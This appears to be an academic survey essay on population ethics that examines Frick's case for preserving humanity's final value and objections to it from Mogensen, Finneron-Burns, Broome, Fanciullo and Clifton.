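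Mogensen argues that what we count as survival should depend on why we want humanity to survive. If we want to conserve something valuable that already exists, it is natural to count descendants who resemble us in mind and body and exclude those who have become radically alien. If we instead want good values to govern the future, we may welcome large changes, as long as they happen for the right reasons. The difference matters less over the next few decades, because if humanity survives them, it will probably be as *Homo sapiens*.

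In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns thinks Frick's argument depends on an ambiguity. Frick says we can cherish a thing's final value without wanting more instances of it. If the thing is human beings, she argues, we could respect their value and still let them die out by creating no more. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. If the thing is humanity, she says, he has to explain how it can continue without new people. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die.

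The forest example seems to support Frick's view more than it undermines it. As with the white rhinos, wanting a forest to last gives us a reason to replace its trees but no reason to plant as many as the land will hold. Frick's argument doesn't require him to claim that humanity could survive without new people.

Finneron-Burns concludes that we should define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would be extinct if a virus permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason, if a world government made every life wretched, or if computer copies of human minds replaced us, however well the copies lived. She suggests that human bodies may matter because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if they make no difference from the point of view of the universe.

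Building flourishing into the definition has the odd result that humanity would come back from extinction if the wretched people overthrew their government, although nobody had ever stopped being human. It seems better to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state. Frick can then explain what had gone wrong, because he thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on".

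Digital successors are a harder case for Frick. He bases humanity's value on capacities such as language, moral thought and the appreciation of art, and a digital mind might have all of these. It might also remember us and carry on our projects, which would preserve more of what he cares about than his generations that never meet would. But capacities alone can't explain why we should keep humanity if other beings could have them to a greater degree. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Frick could resist Shiller's conclusion by adopting Cohen's bias towards keeping the valuable things we already have. He would then have a stronger reason than Ord to want our descendants to remain human.

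## Do the main objections defeat the argument?

The best-known objection to Frick's neutrality about extra lives is Broome's. It concerns cases where a new person arrives and somebody else's well-being changes at the same time. Frick discusses it with three outcomes, in which each number is a person's lifetime well-being and Ω again marks someone who never exists:

A = (3, 2, 5, Ω)
B = (3, 2, 5, 1)
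C = (3, 2, 4, 4)

B is A with a fourth person added, whose life is worth living, so by the intuition of neutrality B is neither better nor worse than A. C contains the same four people as B, but the third has one unit less and the fourth has three more. C seems better than B because it has more well-being and those two share it more equally. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. So C is not worse than A.

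Yet C differs from A in only two ways. The third person has lost a unit, which is bad, and a fourth person exists with a life worth living, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy because the neutral change has cancelled the bad one. He also thinks it defeats the purpose of the intuition, because economists can't safely leave descendants out when they value road safety if extra people can cancel benefits and losses to everyone else.

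Frick accepts that the added life can cancel the loss. This looks impossible only if we assume that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall, which he calls the decomposition principle. Frick takes "neutral" to mean "on a par", and when two things are on a par, a small loss to one need not make it the worse of the two. The principle would hold if "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero".

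Greedy neutrality can also help Frick. Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction, because some of the billions of future people would surely be miserable, and the happiness of the rest would count for nothing. Mogensen replies that this argument relies on the decomposition principle too. He adapts a case from Tomi Francis with three outcomes: (5, Ω, Ω), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). The third is plausibly better than the second, since one person loses two units and another gains four. By neutrality, the first is not better than the second, so it can't be better than the third either, even though the third contains a life not worth living. So a future with a few miserable lives among many good ones need not be worse than extinction.

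### When neutral lives cancel gains

Mogensen then uses greedy neutrality against Frick, with another three outcomes: (5, Ω), (6, 1) and (5, 5). By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5, Ω). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), because the same two people exist and they have more well-being, equally shared. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, Ω). Adding a second life worth living, which is supposed to be neutral, has this time cancelled the first person's gain of one unit.

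If humanity survives, we keep something of final value, which is good, and a great many people come into existence, which is neutral. Mogensen worries that the neutral lives could cancel the good of keeping humanity, so that survival would not be better than extinction even if everyone in the future had a life well worth living.

The effect grows with the number of people added, though he doesn't discuss this. In his example, one newcomer at level 1 could cancel any gain of less than four units to the first person, because (5, 5) would still contain more well-being. A thousand newcomers at level 1 could cancel any gain of less than 4,000 units. So the enormous future populations that totalists count in favour of survival may make it harder for Frick to say that survival is better.

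Mogensen says only that neutral lives could conceivably cancel humanity's final value, and the example does not prove that they do. To extend it, we need to compare ordinary survival with a third outcome. In this outcome, the same future people exist and have far better lives, but whatever gave humanity its final value has gone, perhaps because each generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the others. If this outcome is better than ordinary survival, and is neutral compared with extinction, then ordinary survival isn't better than extinction. Frick could deny that the third outcome is better than ordinary survival. But he would then have to hold that no improvement in those people's lives, however large, could make up for losing humanity's final value, which is much more than he sets out to defend.

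Frick has an easier reply, since he never needed survival to be better overall. He concludes that we have a pro tanto reason to keep humanity going. In Mogensen's example, we still have a reason to give the first person the extra unit, even if doing so makes the outcome no better overall. Mogensen asks which outcomes are better and sets aside moral questions that don't depend on the answer.

The reason for survival that this reply preserves can determine what people ought to do. In Glover's case, humanity's final value gives people a reason not to take the drug, while the pleasures of the drug and the trouble of raising children are reasons to take it. The happy lives of their descendants are not another reason to take it, since neutral lives are not a drawback. If the reason for survival is stronger, people ought to refuse the drug, even though survival may not be the better outcome. A consequentialist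 will find this absurd, but Frick holds that our reasons explain which outcomes are better, not the reverse.

If we accept this reply, though, anyone who decides what to do by comparing how good the outcomes are, as longtermists usually do, can't simply add humanity's final value to the benefits of survival. The earlier comparison, in terms of present deaths, between a programme to reduce extinction risk and mosquito nets assumed that we could.

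### Frick's second thoughts

In 2022 Frick revised his view so that added lives need not cancel a loss. Mogensen describes the revised view using (5, Ω), (5, 1) and (4, 4), a smaller version of Broome's case. The argument that neutrality is greedy depends on comparing these outcomes two at a time and then combining the results. On the revised view we can't combine those results, because an outcome's value can depend on what else we could have chosen.

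If the only options are (5, Ω) and (4, 4), (5, Ω) is better, since everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than everyone in (5, Ω). If the only options are (5, Ω) and (5, 1), (5, 1) is not worse. But if all three are available, (5, 1) becomes worse than (5, Ω). Choosing (5, 1) would then be unjust to the second person, who could have had 4, and Frick thinks such an injustice makes the world go worse.

Mogensen's first doubt is that outcomes can come about naturally, without anybody choosing them, and then there is no set of options for their value to depend on. The second is that it is hard to see why (4, 4) should be worse than (5, Ω) when we can choose between them but no worse when we can't. Frick explained why (4, 4) is worse by saying that everyone in it is worse off, which is just as true if nobody chose it.

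The absence of a choice matters less here than in population ethics generally, because the question is whether we should prevent an avoidable extinction. The other doubt seems more serious. An asteroid would leave the same empty planet whether nobody could have deflected it or we let it through, and most people would expect the loss to be equally bad.

The revision would block Mogensen's reversal, which also combines comparisons between pairs of outcomes. But it would block Frick's answer to Holtug for the same reason, so he would need another explanation of why a few miserable lives don't make survival worse than extinction. He could say that humanity's final value outweighs those lives, but he would then have to say how many it can outweigh.

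### Is humanity worth preserving?

Mogensen also questions Frick's first premise, that humanity has the kind of value that calls for preservation. He starts from Cohen's conservatism about value, in which Cohen distinguished personal valuing, wanting to keep a thing because of its relation to you, from particular valuing, wanting to keep it for what it is. You might value a chipped mug personally because you have drunk from it for twenty years, but you can want the Grand Canyon preserved without ever having been there. Frick needs particular valuing because he wants a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on what it means to us.

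Cohen also required that a thing be valuable on the whole, not only in some respect, for his bias towards keeping valuable things to apply. He did not think conservatives should preserve an unjust social order just because there was something good about it. Mogensen applies this condition to humanity. If our survival would involve so much suffering that totalists would prefer extinction, he thinks this would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole, in which case Cohen's bias would not apply. So conservatism probably can't justify our survival when totalism implies that extinction would be better.

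Frick already accepts that we should not continue humanity if our descendants' lives would not be worth living. He could, however, resist an objection based on the suffering of other animals. If a thing's usefulness is no part of its final value, the harm it does shouldn't count against its final value either. A tiger that kills villagers is as magnificent as any other tiger, although the villagers may have to shoot it. On this reply, which is not Frick's own, humanity keeps its final value, and the harm it causes is a separate reason against its survival.

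Human cruelty is harder to dismiss as a side effect. Frick bases humanity's value partly on our capacity for moral thought, and people who commit atrocities have that capacity but ignore it. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy if humankind ended", because humanity had lost its worthy status by committing it. Mogensen finds the remark unclear, but suggests Nozick may have meant that we can no longer value humanity as we might value the paintings of Fra Angelico.

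Nozick's view makes most sense if humanity earned its status by behaving well. Frick doesn't claim that it did, and the capacities he has in mind survived the Holocaust. The victims were also part of humanity, and it would be strange if their murder made humanity less worth preserving. Even so, Frick's comparison of humanity with great works of art leaves out what troubles Nozick, because artworks can't commit crimes.

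Finally, Mogensen argues that conservatives have special reason to object to what humans have done to other species. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and losses on the same scale could follow within as little as three centuries. Conservatives want to keep the particular species we have, so they can take little consolation from the biologist Chris Thomas's point that life becomes more diverse again after each mass extinction. Tropical rainforests, for example, arose after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Mogensen also mentions the warning that advanced AI could leave us as vulnerable as other living things now are to us. He finds it striking that we already pose this kind of threat to them.

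Frick can't dismiss the point, because he relies on Holmes Rolston's view that species have value in themselves. But the point gives us a reason to stop destroying other species, which is compatible with a reason to preserve our own. The two reasons would conflict only if humanity could not survive without continuing to destroy other species. In that case, a conservative would have to compare one species with thousands, and Frick offers no way to do so.

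### How much misery could humanity's value outweigh?

Frick accepts that enough misery can defeat the reason to keep humanity going. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that Frick has no principled way of saying how much is enough. Fanciullo opposes any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the well-being of future people. These include Samuel Scheffler's view and that of Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think that we would wrong people who made sacrifices for posterity if there were no posterity. He instead defends the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future is just the total well-being of the people in it.

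Fanciullo imagines a series of possible futures, each differing from the one before only in how well one person's life goes. In the first, everyone's life is barely worth living, and in the last, everyone's life is barely not worth living. He assumes that Frick would judge the first future better than extinction and the last one worse. (If Frick would tolerate the last future, Fanciullo can make the lives in it more miserable and run the argument again.) Somewhere in the series, then, survival stops being better than extinction.

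Suppose there will be ten billion future people, and count each good life as +1 and each bad life as −1. On the welfare aggregation view, survival stops being better than extinction when the lives are evenly divided and the total is zero. If humanity has some added value, survival should still be better at that point. Fanciullo asks whether it would still be better if one of the good lives were bad instead, making the total −2.

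If survival isn't better, humanity's added value is no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. That is too little to explain why extinction would be a catastrophe, as it was supposed to. If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some lower total. Suppose that total is −1 billion. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose that figure over −900 million or −2 billion, and thinks any choice would be arbitrary.

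One might avoid the choice by saying that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit called this relation imprecise equality, and it is close to what Frick means by parity. Fanciullo replies that some future must still be the first that is worse than extinction, and its position would be just as arbitrary. The only principled place for it is the end of the series, where the last life worth living disappears. But he finds it hard to believe that one barely good life among so many bad ones could determine whether a future is worse than extinction.

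The charge of triviality seems to fail against Frick. It assumes that good lives make up for bad ones, so that humanity's added value makes no difference until most lives are bad. But Frick does not count good lives in favour of survival, so for him even one bad life is a reason against it. Suppose humanity's final value can outweigh a billion barely bad lives and no more. Survival could then stop being better than extinction while nine billion people still had lives worth living, but a value that could outweigh a billion bad lives would hardly be trivial. Fanciullo says that his arguments apply to Frick whether or not good lives count, which is true of the charge of arbitrariness but not of the charge of triviality.

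The charge of arbitrariness resembles the puzzle of the heap. If you take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, removing any single grain doesn't seem to turn it into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. Most of us conclude that the word "heap" is vague, not that there are no heaps. Frick could likewise say that the point where survival stops being better than extinction is vague. This explains why we can't find an exact point, but it doesn't fully answer Fanciullo, because we know roughly how much sand makes a heap, while we don't know whether humanity's final value could outweigh a thousand slightly bad lives or a billion.

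A better answer is that the same is true of almost everything we value besides well-being. Suppose firefighters can save a medieval cathedral, but some of them will break bones doing it. Few people could say how many broken bones the cathedral is worth, and any number would look arbitrary. It doesn't follow that the cathedral matters only for the pleasure it gives visitors. If Fanciullo's argument worked against humanity's final value, it would work equally well against the final value of the cathedral, fairness and knowledge. Someone who thinks only well-being matters may welcome that conclusion, but most people would rather doubt the argument.

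Fanciullo partly anticipates this answer. He grants that there may be a fact about how much humanity's added value weighs even if we have no way to discover it, and he says he hasn't shown views like Frick's to be false. He claims we should be suspicious of them when a rival view gives a straightforward answer in every case. But the rival view looks straightforward partly because Fanciullo has stipulated which lives are worth living. If we made a single life worse by adding one hour of pain at a time, it would be just as hard to say when that life stopped being worth living.

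In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton objects to explaining the badness of extinction by the happiness that would be lost. He argues that a large enough dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a utopia, yet losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not. However, Clifton does not side with Frick. He also criticises the view that we should postpone extinction to ensure the "ongoing instantiation of rational activity", because he thinks we have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people.

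This is uncomfortable for Frick, who says much the same about happiness and speaks of the ongoing instantiation of a valuable form of life. If our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existing, our reasons to sustain art and moral thought would seem to be conditional too. Frick could answer that these reasons are conditional on the existence of humanity, not of each new person. Humanity already exists, so the condition is met. We would have had no reason to create it from nothing, just as nobody in the sixteenth century had a reason to create jazz.

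Fanciullo has since narrowed his objection. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes views on which humanity's survival has added value outright from views on which it has that value only if some further condition holds, such as people's lives being good enough. He argues that the recent objections are a problem for the outright views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely, though they face another challenge.

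Frick's article fits either kind of view, since he writes that the reason to ensure humanity's survival would "presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living. If misery outweighs the reason, Frick has to say how much misery it takes. If misery cancels the reason, he only has to say when the reason applies. Humanity's value could still be very great whenever it does, just as a prize for finishing a race within an hour can be worth a million pounds even though a runner who is one second late gets nothing.

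But a strict time limit in a race is easier to accept than a strict cutoff for humanity's value. If that value depended on at least half of all future lives being worth living, making one life slightly worse could remove our strong reason to secure that future. Frick could avoid this by letting the reason weaken gradually as more lives went badly, but he would then have to say how quickly it weakens.
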